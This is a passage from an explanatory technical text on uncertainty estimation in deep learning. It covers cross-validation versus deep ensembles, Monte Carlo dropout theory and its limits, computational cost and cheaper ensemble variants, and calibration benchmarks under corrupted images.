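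Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, checked 14 segmentation studies that used ensembles for uncertainty. Ten used cross-validation networks, and seven of those ten called them a deep ensemble. Only three of the 14 trained an actual deep ensemble. Each cross-validation network is trained with a different 20% of the data left out, so two of them may disagree because one never saw a rare structure, even if the networks in a deep ensemble, all trained on the full data, would agree about it.

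Kirscher and colleagues measured the effect by training both kinds of ensemble in nnU-Net with the same architecture and settings. They used 19 pelvic MRI scans, 89 abdominal CT scans and 749 photographs of the retina, each labelled by several experts. The first row of the table uses the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and reference outlines. Calibration error is the average calibration error, which is related to the ECE. For the AURC, the risk of each scan or photograph is one minus its Dice score. All values are multiplied by 100, and each cell lists the cross-validation result first and the deep ensemble result second.

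| Measure | Pelvic MRI | Abdominal CT | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice (higher is better) | 84.6 / 85.2 | 93.5 / 93.6 | 93.1 / 93.2 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 19.3 / 16.7 | 19.6 / 18.3 | 19.9 / 17.9 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 9.7 / 9.3 | 4.6 / 4.4 | 5.7 / 5.5 |

The deep ensemble was better calibrated on all three datasets, by a statistically significant margin each time. Kirscher and colleagues recommend it for detecting failures because its AURC was also lower on all three, though none of those differences was significant. On scans and photographs from other sites or patient groups, neither ensemble was consistently better.

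Cross-validation represented disagreement between human experts slightly better. The correlation between the ensemble's entropy map and the map of expert disagreement was 0.503 with cross-validation against 0.492 on the CT scans, and 0.737 against 0.729 on the retina photographs. There was practically no difference on the MRI scans. Kirscher and colleagues suggest that the variation from different training subsets partly resembles the variation between annotators. The differences are too small to justify choosing cross-validation for this alone.

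The experiment doesn't show whether the deep ensemble was better calibrated because of how its members varied or because they had more training data. Each member trained on all the images, 25% more than each cross-validation network. A third ensemble, with five networks trained from different seeds on the same 80% of the images, would have separated the two explanations.

It is also debatable whether variation from the data should count as contamination. Jain and Bates treat sensitivity to the training sample as part of epistemic uncertainty, and changing only the seed doesn't capture it. But the five cross-validation networks don't measure it cleanly either. Any two share three quarters of their training images, and each subset has only one seed, so nobody can tell how much of their disagreement comes from the data and how much from the random start. A study that uses them should therefore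 call them a cross-validation ensemble. A real deep ensemble requires training five more networks, because the cross-validation networks are usually still needed for choosing settings.

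## How does Monte Carlo dropout estimate uncertainty, and how good is the approximation?

Monte Carlo dropout gets many different predictions for an image from one trained network, which avoids training an ensemble of five or ten. It reuses dropout, a technique introduced to prevent networks from learning accidental details of their training images (overfitting). In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) argued that the random variation in a dropout network's outputs approximates Bayesian uncertainty about its weights. The method is popular because it is simple, but researchers still dispute its Bayesian justification.

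### Leaving dropout on

During training, dropout sets each unit in certain layers to zero with probability r, the dropout rate. It draws a new random pattern of zeros, or mask, for every image at every step. Most software divides the surviving activations by 1 − r to keep the average activation the same. Since any unit may be set to zero, the network can't depend too heavily on particular combinations of units. At test time, engineers normally turn dropout off, and the full network makes one deterministic prediction.

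MC dropout keeps the masks:

1. Put a network that was trained with dropout into its usual test mode, then turn the dropout layers back on.
2. Run the image through the network T times, with a new mask each time.
3. Average the T softmax outputs: p̄ = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ.
4. Compute the entropy or mutual information from the same outputs, as for a deep ensemble but with masks in place of seeds.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but considered ten enough for a reasonable estimate.

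"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" tested the method on images using LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the final layer. The network made 100 passes on each of twelve progressively rotated images of the digit 1. It labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. On the middle images, the softmax output for a class could vary from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across passes, so a single pass might have returned a confident wrong answer. The experiment illustrates the idea well, but one rotated digit can't show how reliably the spread identifies errors.

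### The Bayesian argument

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its weights, p(ω). The training images X and labels Y turn the prior into a posterior, p(ω | X, Y), which gives more probability to weights that explain the labels. The ideal prediction averages over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability. This average can't be computed exactly for a deep network, so variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, q(ω), fitted as closely to the posterior as possible.

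Gal and Ghahramani chose the q that dropout itself generates. For layer i,

Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ), where each zᵢⱼ is 1 with probability 1 − r and 0 otherwise.

Mᵢ is the ordinary weight matrix. Each zero in zᵢ sets one column of Mᵢ to zero, which has the same effect as removing the unit that feeds that column. A sample from q is therefore the trained network with some units missing. Training adjusts the matrices M, while the dropout rate stays fixed.

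The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Bringing q closer to the posterior is equivalent to minimising

−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

The first term is the loss on the training labels, averaged over all masks. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior. Drawing one random mask per image gives an unbiased estimate of the first term, and this estimate is the usual dropout loss. With a Gaussian prior, the penalty is approximately proportional to the squared size of the weights. After division by the number of training images N, the objective for a classifier becomes

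(1/N) Σₙ −log p(yₙ | xₙ, ω̂ₙ) + λ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ‖², with λ = (1 − r) l² / 2N

plus a similar term for the biases. Here ω̂ₙ is the masked network used for image n, and l expresses how small the prior expects the weights to be. The λ term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Anyone who trains with dropout and a suitable amount of weight decay is therefore already fitting q, and the T passes at test time are samples from it.

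The full derivation, in an appendix by Gal and Ghahramani (2015), links the network to a deep Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. It approximates the penalty by assuming many hidden units and replacing each exact weight value with a very narrow Gaussian. It also requires dropout before every layer of weights.

The derivation identifies what dropout training minimises, but it doesn't show that the resulting q is close to the true posterior. If no choice of M makes q resemble the posterior, even the best approximation training can find will be poor.

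### How the dropout rate sets the spread

Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the difference between their logits is the sum of 20 contributions of 0.1, one from each penultimate feature. Without dropout, the difference is 2 and the top class has a probability of 0.881. Dropout before the final layer leaves the average difference at 2 and gives it a variance of

(r / (1 − r)) · Σⱼ cⱼ²

where cⱼ is the contribution of feature j.

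| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the logit difference | Top-class probability one standard deviation below and above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.149 | 0.864 to 0.896 |
| 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.855 to 0.902 |
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.825 to 0.920 |

The standard deviation triples from the top row to the bottom, even though the image and the weights are the same in every row. It therefore can't be used to measure how uncertain the model is unless there is some reason to trust the dropout rate. The ranking of images by uncertainty is less sensitive to the rate, because multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor leaves their order unchanged.

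In practice, training adapts the weights to the rate. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, calculated the result for a network whose output is just the sum of K equal weights, each dropped with probability r. The work extends and corrects a 2016 analysis by Ian Osband. If the training targets have mean ȳ, squared-error training gives an output variance of

K r (1 − r) ȳ² / (K − Kr + r)²

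With K = 500 and ȳ = 10, the variance is 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples or their noise. Verdoja and Kyrki trained such networks on 3,200 targets and measured variances of 0.058 and 0.214. When they raised the standard deviation of the targets from 1 to 10, the variances rose only to 0.076 and 0.249. The textbook variance of a mean estimated from 3,200 values would rise a hundredfold, from 0.0003 to 0.031.

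The formula also makes the variance proportional to ȳ², so larger outputs look more uncertain. Verdoja and Kyrki found the same dependence on the dropout rate and the output size in a small non-linear network. But when the final layer had a bias term and the target was a noisy constant, the network learned to set its weights to zero and predict the constant from the bias alone, so the spread disappeared. Gal and Ghahramani had reported a case where dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave almost the same uncertainty by the end of training, which suggests that training can sometimes compensate for the rate, but users can't count on it.

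In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved more generally that copying every training example any number of times doesn't change the dropout distribution, because the average loss stays the same. A Bayesian posterior would narrow, since the copies would count as new evidence. They admit that the example is somewhat contrived. Their proof also holds the regularizer fixed, whereas the Bayesian derivation reduces weight decay as the number of training examples grows. But weaker weight decay doesn't remove the spread, because the dropout masks still delete the same share of units.

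### Learning the rate from data

The obvious defence is to let the data determine the rate. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, works out the consequences. When the rate can vary, the penalty for a layer with K inputs includes the term

−(K/N) · [−r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]

The expression in brackets is the entropy of a single on-off choice, which is greatest at r = 0.5, so the term pushes the rate towards 0.5, more strongly in larger layers. Its weight falls as N grows, and the loss on the labels, which favours less noise, gradually dominates. For linear regression, the chapter proves that the best rate falls to zero with unlimited data, leaving a single setting of the weights, as expected of a posterior.

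Gradient descent can't adjust a dropout rate through masks made of exact zeros and ones, so concrete dropout uses continuous mask values that are nearly always close to 0 or 1. The thesis tested it on noisy points from a straight line, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the training set grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the epistemic uncertainty fell. The learned rates also fell, from about 0.5 to between 0.1 and 0.2, except in the input layer, where they were near zero. This answers the claim that dropout can't respond to the amount of data. However, 10,000 points leave very little doubt about a straight line, so rates of 0.1 to 0.2 still seem high. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that learned rates improve the approximation but note that nothing guarantees how quickly it improves.

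The variational objective is also an unreliable way to choose the dropout rate. In another experiment in the thesis, rates with a better objective usually gave better predictions on test data, but under one assumption about the noise, a rate of 0.5 had a better objective than no dropout and gave worse predictions. Choosing the rate by log-likelihood on held-out images avoids this problem but requires training several networks.

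Many users do neither. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) used MC dropout in a convolutional network that classified galaxy shapes, and it describes its dropout rate of 0.5 as an arbitrary choice that followed convention. Poor tuning can also make the method look worse than it is. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines* (2018) found that MC dropout matched or beat several supposedly better methods when all used the same experimental settings.

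### Uncertainty away from the training data

A learned dropout rate can shrink the spread everywhere, but epistemic uncertainty should also vary between inputs, being low near the training data and higher where there is none. Researchers have mostly tested this with regression, where they can plot the uncertainty against the input.

Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2022), in *NOMU*, trained networks on eight noise-free points from each of ten one-dimensional functions, repeating this 500 times per function. With no noise, an exact Bayesian posterior has zero uncertainty at the training points. MC dropout's uncertainty bands did not narrow at these points and widened only slightly away from them. Deep ensembles produced bands with somewhat arbitrary shapes that were sometimes too wide at the training points.

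They also drew 200 functions from a Bayesian neural network, so that the average negative log-likelihood measured how far each method was from the exact posterior. With one input, MC dropout (−0.34) and deep ensembles (−0.38) were nearly equal. With two inputs, the ensembles were clearly better, at −0.77 against −0.33. The paper introduces a competing method, which did well on these tests because it is designed for scarce, noise-free data. On nine real datasets with noise, MC dropout was more competitive, and a better-tuned version had a lower negative log-likelihood than the original on all nine.

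Foong and three co-authors (2019) proved that, for some simple datasets, MC dropout in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) cannot fit two well-separated clusters of data confidently and also become more uncertain between them. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks, which are more flexible.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (December 2025) tested deeper but still small networks in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. In the main task, models learned a wavy curve from 15, 50 or 150 noisy points with a gap in the middle. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with a Markov chain, a slow method that approximates the posterior closely on small problems.

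Both Bayesian models had narrow confidence intervals near the training points and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The intervals from MC dropout had nearly the same width everywhere and were sometimes narrower outside the training range than within it. More noise in the data widened them about equally in all regions. In a second task with two inputs, the Gaussian process's uncertainty rose inside a circular hole in the data, while MC dropout's variance stayed constant there despite large errors.

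The uncertainty had a similar shape for all four random seeds, although the average predictions differed. Combining the seeds produced intervals that widened in the gap and outside the range, because the networks disagreed most where they had little data. Networks trained from different seeds without dropout came even closer to the Bayesian results. In this experiment, the useful disagreement came from the seeds, as in a deep ensemble, rather than from the dropout masks.

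The comparison has some weaknesses. The Gaussian process used a kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs) that by design makes uncertainty rise away from the data. The dropout network used ReLU units while the Bayesian network used smooth ones, so their posteriors would have differed anyway. The dropout rate also stayed at 0.15 as the data grew tenfold. Gal and Ghahramani had found that uncertainty did grow far from the data in a ReLU network with 1,024 units per layer, using about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before anyone rejects the method entirely.

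None of these experiments involved images, and image classifiers differ in two important ways. They learn features from many thousands of examples, so distance from the training data has no simple meaning in terms of pixels. They also pass their logits through softmax, so a constant spread in the logits doesn't produce a constant spread in the probabilities. With two classes and a standard deviation of 0.447 in the logit difference, the range within one standard deviation of the mean covers probabilities from 0.39 to 0.61 when the mean difference is 0, but only 0.996 to 0.998 when it is 6.

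MC dropout in a classifier can therefore rank images sensibly even if its masks add the same noise to every image. But in that case it mostly measures how close the classes are to a tie, which one forward pass already shows. The regression results give good reason to doubt that dropout can detect unfamiliar images. The previous section's letter experiment, in which dropout gave some letters almost no entropy, supports that doubt. The regression results are weaker evidence about how well dropout detects errors on familiar images, which researchers have tested directly.

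### Posterior samples or an ensemble with shared weights?

Some critics reject the Bayesian interpretation altogether. With K units that can drop out, there are 2^K possible masks, so q gives all its probability to a finite set of networks. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) objects that the true weights almost certainly lie outside this set and therefore have probability zero. *Variational Bayesian Dropout Pitfalls and Fixes* points out that the KL divergence between a distribution on isolated points and a continuous posterior is not finite, so strictly speaking, the objective that dropout supposedly minimises doesn't exist.

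Gal and Ghahramani keep the divergence finite by giving each point a tiny width, but the divergence grows without limit as the width shrinks. "Deep Insights" offers a neater solution, which is to choose a prior over only the finitely many numbers a computer can represent. The divergence is then finite, and its gradients are unchanged. This makes the objective valid, but it doesn't bring the finite set of masked networks any closer to the posterior of an ordinary Bayesian network.

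Many researchers still call MC dropout Bayesian. In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) treat it as a lightweight Bayesian baseline but criticise its fixed masks as too rigid. They add that even Concrete dropout learns only one dropout rate per layer, whereas other variational methods learn a separate uncertainty for each weight.

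MC dropout can also be justified without Bayesian theory, as an ensemble with shared weights. Each mask selects a smaller network from the full one, and averaging their probabilities can lower the log loss for the same reason as in a deep ensemble. However, these networks are far from independent. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural Network-based Turbulence Closures* (2024), a study of fluid simulation, argues that this dependence probably confines the samples to one mode of the posterior. Its MC dropout model was slightly less accurate than an ensemble of 40 networks.

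Gal and Ghahramani, however, call q highly multimodal. Both descriptions can be right. In weight space, q has many separate peaks, one for each mask, but every peak is a thinned version of the same trained network. This fits Fort and colleagues' finding that such samples disagree less than networks trained from separate random starts. The ensemble interpretation explains why averaging over masks can help and why masks produce less disagreement than seeds. It doesn't justify treating the disagreement between masks as a measurement of epistemic uncertainty.

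### Using dropout in vision networks

Many vision networks are trained with little or no dropout. The standard ResNet-50 contains none, and training recipes for vision transformers often set the rate to zero or close to it. At a rate of zero, all T passes give the same output and the mutual information is zero. An engineer can insert dropout layers into a finished network, but its weights weren't trained to work with missing units, and the Bayesian argument no longer applies. The added noise may also reduce accuracy. For these networks, MC dropout requires retraining or at least fine-tuning, so it isn't always a post-hoc method.

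The theory also requires dropout before every layer of weights, but convolutional networks of the time usually had it only before the fully connected layers at the end. Omitting dropout from a layer amounts to treating that layer's weights as known exactly. Gal and Ghahramani explain that ordinary dropout after convolutions had often hurt performance, though averaging predictions over dropout masks at test time worked much better in some architectures.

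If the only dropout is before the final linear layer, the penultimate features h are identical in every pass. The variance of the logit for class k is then

Var(zₖ) = (r / (1 − r)) · Σⱼ Wₖⱼ² hⱼ²

When dropout is applied only at the last layer, one can compute the uncertainty estimate from a single forward pass, because the features and weights already determine it. Repeated sampling only approximates that value and can't show whether the features themselves are unreliable. Dropout in earlier layers does change the features. Verdoja and Kyrki recommend confining dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely in size, because later non-linear layers can weaken the link between an output's size and its apparent uncertainty.

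The effect of network size is unclear. "Deep Insights" recommends large networks because they can explain the same data in more ways, which should increase uncertainty far from the data. But Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that epistemic uncertainty collapsed in large Bayesian deep learning models. Results from small dropout networks may therefore not hold for large vision models.

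A common programming mistake can also spoil the scores. In PyTorch and similar software, the easiest way to turn dropout on is to switch the whole network to training mode, which also changes batch normalisation. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each channel of activations and divides by a standard deviation. In test mode it uses averages stored during training, but in training mode it computes both values from the current batch, so the prediction for a scan depends on the other scans in the batch. For example, with a stored mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, an activation of 3 becomes 1. If the current batch has a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation, the activation becomes 0.5.

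Training mode usually updates the stored averages too, so the test images can alter later predictions even after the network returns to test mode. In some transformers it also turns on stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks at random. Putting the full network in test mode and then activating only the dropout layers avoids these problems. To check the code, one can set every dropout rate to zero and confirm that the output matches the ordinary test prediction.

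## What do the two methods cost, and how can the cost be cut?

A deep ensemble multiplies the cost of training, storage and prediction by the number of networks. MC dropout leaves training and storage alone but usually needs many more passes per image. With one ordinary network as the unit, the costs are:

| Method | Training runs | Stored weights | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
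| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MC dropout with 50 passes | 1 | 1 | 50 |

ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters, which take up 102 MB at four bytes each, so an ensemble of five copies needs 512 MB. One forward pass takes about 4.1 billion multiply-add operations. The ensemble therefore needs about 20 billion per image, and MC dropout with 50 passes needs about 205 billion.

Which method takes less time overall depends on how many images it will process. *neuralGAM* (2025), which describes a package for statistical modelling, gives the total time for dropout with 150 passes as T + 150P, where T is the time to train one model and P is the time to run it once over all the inputs. An ensemble of ten networks takes 10T + 10P. T is usually much larger than P, so dropout is normally much faster.

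MC dropout takes less total computation than a deep ensemble for a researcher with one test set, but a deployed system keeps receiving new images. If training on an image takes three times as much computation as a forward pass, training ResNet-50 for 90 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images takes about as much as 346 million forward passes. Training the four extra networks in a five-network ensemble therefore takes as much as about 1.4 billion passes. MC dropout with 50 passes per image uses 45 more than the ensemble, so the ensemble takes less total computation after about 31 million images. A factory camera photographing ten parts a second would reach that number in five weeks of continuous use.

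Fifty passes may be more than the user needs. If the probability of a class has a standard deviation of 0.1 between passes, the error in its average is about 0.1/√T, or 0.032 with ten passes, 0.014 with 50 and 0.007 with 200. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes for two-class problems and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. Extra passes only reduce this sampling noise, so they can't correct a badly chosen dropout rate.

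### What parallel hardware saves

Dropout passes don't depend on each other, so a GPU can process 50 copies of an image as one batch, each with its own mask. If most of the GPU would otherwise be idle, the batch may take little longer than a single image. But the batch still requires 50 times as many operations, so a server that already keeps its GPU busy will handle roughly a fiftieth as many images per second. Five ensemble members can finish in the same time as one if each has its own GPU. On a shared GPU, they are harder to combine into one batch than dropout passes because each member has different weights.

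In *U-SEG* (2026), Smith and Ferrie timed a segmentation network with a ResNet-50 backbone on one Nvidia RTX 4090. They produced up to 20 predictions per image, using dropout, altered copies of the image, earlier video frames and combinations of these. The time per image was roughly proportional to the number of predictions. The measured time included matching objects across predictions and computing uncertainty scores, work that also takes longer with more predictions.

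An engineer can avoid much of the repetition when dropout is confined to the later layers. Everything before the first active dropout layer gives the same output in every pass, so it needs to run only once. If a fraction s of the computation comes after that point, T passes cost as much as

1 + (T − 1)s

ordinary passes. With s = 0.1, 50 passes cost 5.9, close to an ensemble of five. In ResNet-50 the final layer accounts for only 0.05% of the computation, so 50 passes with dropout just before it cost about 1.02. The program has to store the intermediate result explicitly, because simply calling the network 50 times repeats everything.

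Small processors have less spare capacity for running passes in parallel. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, timed LeNet-5 on two ARM processors, the Cortex-A72 and A76. The comparison included an ensemble of ten networks and a single network with ten final layers, or heads, that share all earlier layers. The times are for a batch of 128 images, after a compiler had tuned the code for each processor.

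| Model | Multiply-adds (millions) | A72 | A76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 36.0 | 8.2 ms | 2.6 ms |
| One network with ten heads | 37.0 | 7.9 ms | 3.0 ms |
| Ten networks | 360.5 | 81.7 ms | 25.5 ms |

Running ten networks took ten times as long as running one, while using ten heads added almost no time. Tuning the code made as much difference as the number of networks, since one network with untuned code took 26.5 ms on the A76, slightly longer than ten networks with tuned code.

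### Sharing most of the weights

Klein's ten-headed network is a last-layer ensemble. In *Last-layer committee machines for uncertainty estimations of benthic imagery*, Gillis, Xu and colleagues (2025) built another, with 100 heads on one network, to classify photographs of the seafloor. Each head is a single linear layer with its own random starting weights and its own loss. In their example, the shared layers have 100,000 parameters and each head has 1,000. Running a one-headed network 100 times with dropout uses about 10 million parameters, counting each parameter every time it is used. The 100-headed network runs once and uses 200,000, a reduction of 98%.

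That figure is for computation only. The committee stores about twice as many parameters as the network with one head, and can store far more when there are many classes. For ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, 100 heads would need 205 million parameters, eight times as many as the whole one-head network.

All the heads also receive the same features, so differences between their predictions don't reflect uncertainty about the features themselves. Klein's version adds a loss term that pushes the heads' predictions apart on images unlike the training data. The loss term requires a suitable set of such images and careful tuning, and poor choices can reduce accuracy.

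BatchEnsemble varies every layer while storing only one full set of weights. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, give member i the weight matrix

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

where W is shared, rᵢ and sᵢ are two vectors belonging to that member, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrix rᵢ sᵢᵀ has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of each other. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds only 1,024 numbers. Four members increased the parameters of a ResNet-32 by 10%.

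The program never has to build Wᵢ. It can multiply the inputs by rᵢ, apply the shared weights, and multiply the outputs by sᵢ:

Wᵢᵀx = (Wᵀ(x ∘ rᵢ)) ∘ sᵢ

For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), with r = (1, −1), s = (1, 2) and x = (1, 1). Multiplying x by r gives (1, −1), multiplying that by the shared weights W gives (−2, −2), and multiplying by s gives (−2, −4). Building Wᵢ first, with rows (1, 4) and (−3, −8), gives the same answer. Since all members share W, one large batch can contain a copy of each image for each member.

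Wen and colleagues report that a BatchEnsemble with four members ran three times as fast as an ordinary ensemble of four. But every layer still processes four copies of each image, so most of the speedup comes from using the GPU more fully. On a processor that is already busy, BatchEnsemble saves memory but little time.

Multi-input multi-output (MIMO) networks avoid the copies by training all the ensemble members inside one network. With three members, the input layer takes three images at once and the output layer has three heads. During training the images are different, and each head learns to classify its own. At test time the program feeds in the same image three times and averages the three answers. This works because large networks have enough spare capacity for several nearly independent subnetworks to form. The subnetworks compete for that capacity, so three or four is usually the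 limit.

*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) separates the ensemble members within one network by using grouped convolutions, which divide a layer's channels into groups and connect each output channel only to inputs from its own group. The number of weights in a convolution grows with the square of its width, so four subnetworks, each half as wide as the original, have as many weights in total as the original (4 × (1/2)² = 1). Each member is therefore smaller than the original network, which matters more on difficult data. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) found packed ensembles underwhelming with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, probably because the network had less spare capacity there than on small datasets such as CIFAR.

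### Saving only training, or only test time

Training a snapshot ensemble takes only as much computation as training one network. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, repeatedly falls and then jumps back up. Each time it falls, the network converges to a solution and the program saves the weights as a snapshot. The jump then moves the network towards another solution. Prediction still requires storing and running every snapshot, and Fort and colleagues found that predictions differ less between snapshots from one run than between separately trained networks.

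In *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Thuy and Benoit (2024) measured the costs of several of these methods relative to those of one network. They used LeNet-5 on an Nvidia RTX A5000 to classify synthetic images of industrial parts.

| Method | Members | Training | Prediction time | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
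| Snapshot ensemble | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| BatchEnsemble | 8 | 1.85 | about 1.5 | about 1.1 |
| MIMO | 3 | 1.5 | about 1.15 | about 1 |

BatchEnsemble and MIMO trained for 50% more rounds because they learned more slowly. BatchEnsemble matched the deep ensemble's accuracy of about 98.6%, while the snapshot ensemble (97.2%) and MIMO (96.6%) were less accurate than a single network (97.7%). The prediction times probably make the methods look faster than they would with larger networks and images, since a network with 81,000 parameters and images of 32 × 32 pixels leaves most of a modern GPU idle.

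A cascade reduces test time without changing the ensemble. It runs one network on every image and the others only on images that need them. If the score is used only to decide whether to accept an image or send it to a person, these are the images whose first score is close to the threshold. When a fifth of the images go through four more networks, the average is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 passes per image. The user still has to train and store all five networks, and images that need all five take as long as before.

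If memory allows only a few ensemble members, it may be worth making each one Bayesian. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that this generally beat plain ensembles when there were few members. With ten or more, plain ensembles did better on familiar data, and the Bayesian versions kept only a very small lead on unfamiliar data. The paper recommends treating only the last layer as uncertain when memory is limited. Some methods that treat all the weights as uncertain need more memory than adding ordinary members would.

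### Distilling an ensemble into one network

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the predictions of a trained ensemble. The simplest student learns the ensemble's average probabilities and then needs only one pass. But the average doesn't show whether the members disagreed or all gave the classes equal probabilities.

One remedy is to give each teacher network its own student. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) does this by training each member of a BatchEnsemble to copy a different teacher. Another is distribution distillation, in which the student predicts how the teachers' answers are distributed. The student can output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities. With two classes, parameters (50, 50) and (0.1, 0.1) both have an average of (0.5, 0.5), but the first distribution concentrates near a tie and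 the second puts most of its weight near certainty for one class or the other. A single pass can therefore distinguish agreement among the teachers from disagreement, at least on images resembling those used for distillation.

*Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposed a Gaussian distribution over the logits instead. The student network outputs an average and a set of factors. Multiplying the factors by random numbers produces as many simulated ensemble members as the user wants, without running the network again. The paper compared this student with others on CIFAR-100.

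| Model | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher ensemble | 81.4% | 0.717 | 1.4% |
| Separate small students | 79.3% | 1.041 | 12.9% |
| Dirichlet student | 67.6% | 1.236 | 7.4% |
| Gaussian student | 79.7% | 0.897 | 9.5% |

Every student lost much of the teacher's calibration. The Gaussian student had the best accuracy and likelihood, while the Dirichlet student had a lower ECE but lost almost 14 percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.9% for the teacher and between 2.1% and 4.2% for the students. The students were meant to be smaller than the teachers, so some of the loss may come from their size. Distillation also requires more computation during training, since the whole ensemble must be trained before the student can learn from it.

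### How many networks is a shortcut worth?

In 2020, Ashukha and colleagues proposed comparing methods by their deep ensemble equivalent, the number of independently trained networks an ensemble needs to reach the same log-likelihood on test images. They calculated it after rescaling every method's logits on held-out data, as they recommend for any comparison by log-likelihood. Most of the popular methods they tested averaged dozens of predictions but matched ensembles of only a few networks. With the same amount of computation at test time, deep ensembles did best.

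They also found that test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over altered copies of an image, such as flipped or cropped ones, was a surprisingly strong baseline. It improved many of the other methods without extra training or storage. It also works with networks that have no dropout, but every copy needs its own full pass because the altered pixels change the computation from the first layer onwards. The amount of computation also depends on image size. In a convolutional network, adding copies at 0.8 and 1.25 times the original width and height takes about as much computation as 1 + 0.64 + 1.56 = 3.2 ordinary passes.

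The alterations should resemble those used in training. Random noise made Smith and Ferrie's network much worse, probably because the network had never trained with it, so they left it out. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) describes disagreement between altered copies as sensitivity to changes that shouldn't affect the prediction, whereas dropout tests sensitivity to the weights.

Kim, Yoon and Lee (2024) provide newer measurements in *Fast Ensembling with Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge*. Their method runs one ensemble member and passes its features and logits to a small network, called a bridge, that predicts the ensemble's average. They trained each bridge on an ensemble of three, and a pair of bridges on an ensemble of five. The last three columns of the table give the deep ensemble equivalent.

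| Method | Computation per image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student distilled from three networks | 1.0 | below 1 | below 1 | below 1 |
| One network and one bridge | about 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| One network and two bridges | 1.3 to 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

The fractions come from interpolation. On CIFAR-10, the NLL was 0.2489 for two networks, 0.2252 for three and 0.2403 for the single bridge. The bridge was 36% of the way from two networks to three, so its value is 2.36. A value below 1 means the student's likelihood was worse than an ordinary network's, even though its accuracy was slightly higher (92.0% against 91.3% on CIFAR-10).

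Despite its deep ensemble equivalent of 2.4, the single bridge had an ECE of 6.7% on CIFAR-10, about the same as one network (6.6%) and worse than three (4.7%). The bridge also predicts only the ensemble's average, so anyone who wants the mutual information still has to run the separate networks.

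## How well calibrated are their probabilities?

A network can be well calibrated on its test set but badly calibrated on the images it is used on. Blur or noise usually lowers the network's accuracy more than its confidence, so it becomes overconfident. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under such changes in the data, and later studies still follow its protocol.

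### The 2019 benchmark

For images, Ovadia and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST, a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They tested LeNet on digits rotated or shifted sideways, and the two ResNets on images altered by 16 kinds of corruption, including Gaussian blur, each at five intensities. A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the original labels applied and they could measure calibration as usual.

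The methods included a single network with and without temperature scaling (explained below), MC dropout with 128 passes, dropout before the last layer only, and an ensemble of ten networks. The table summarises their ECE over the corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
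| One network, temperature-scaled | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
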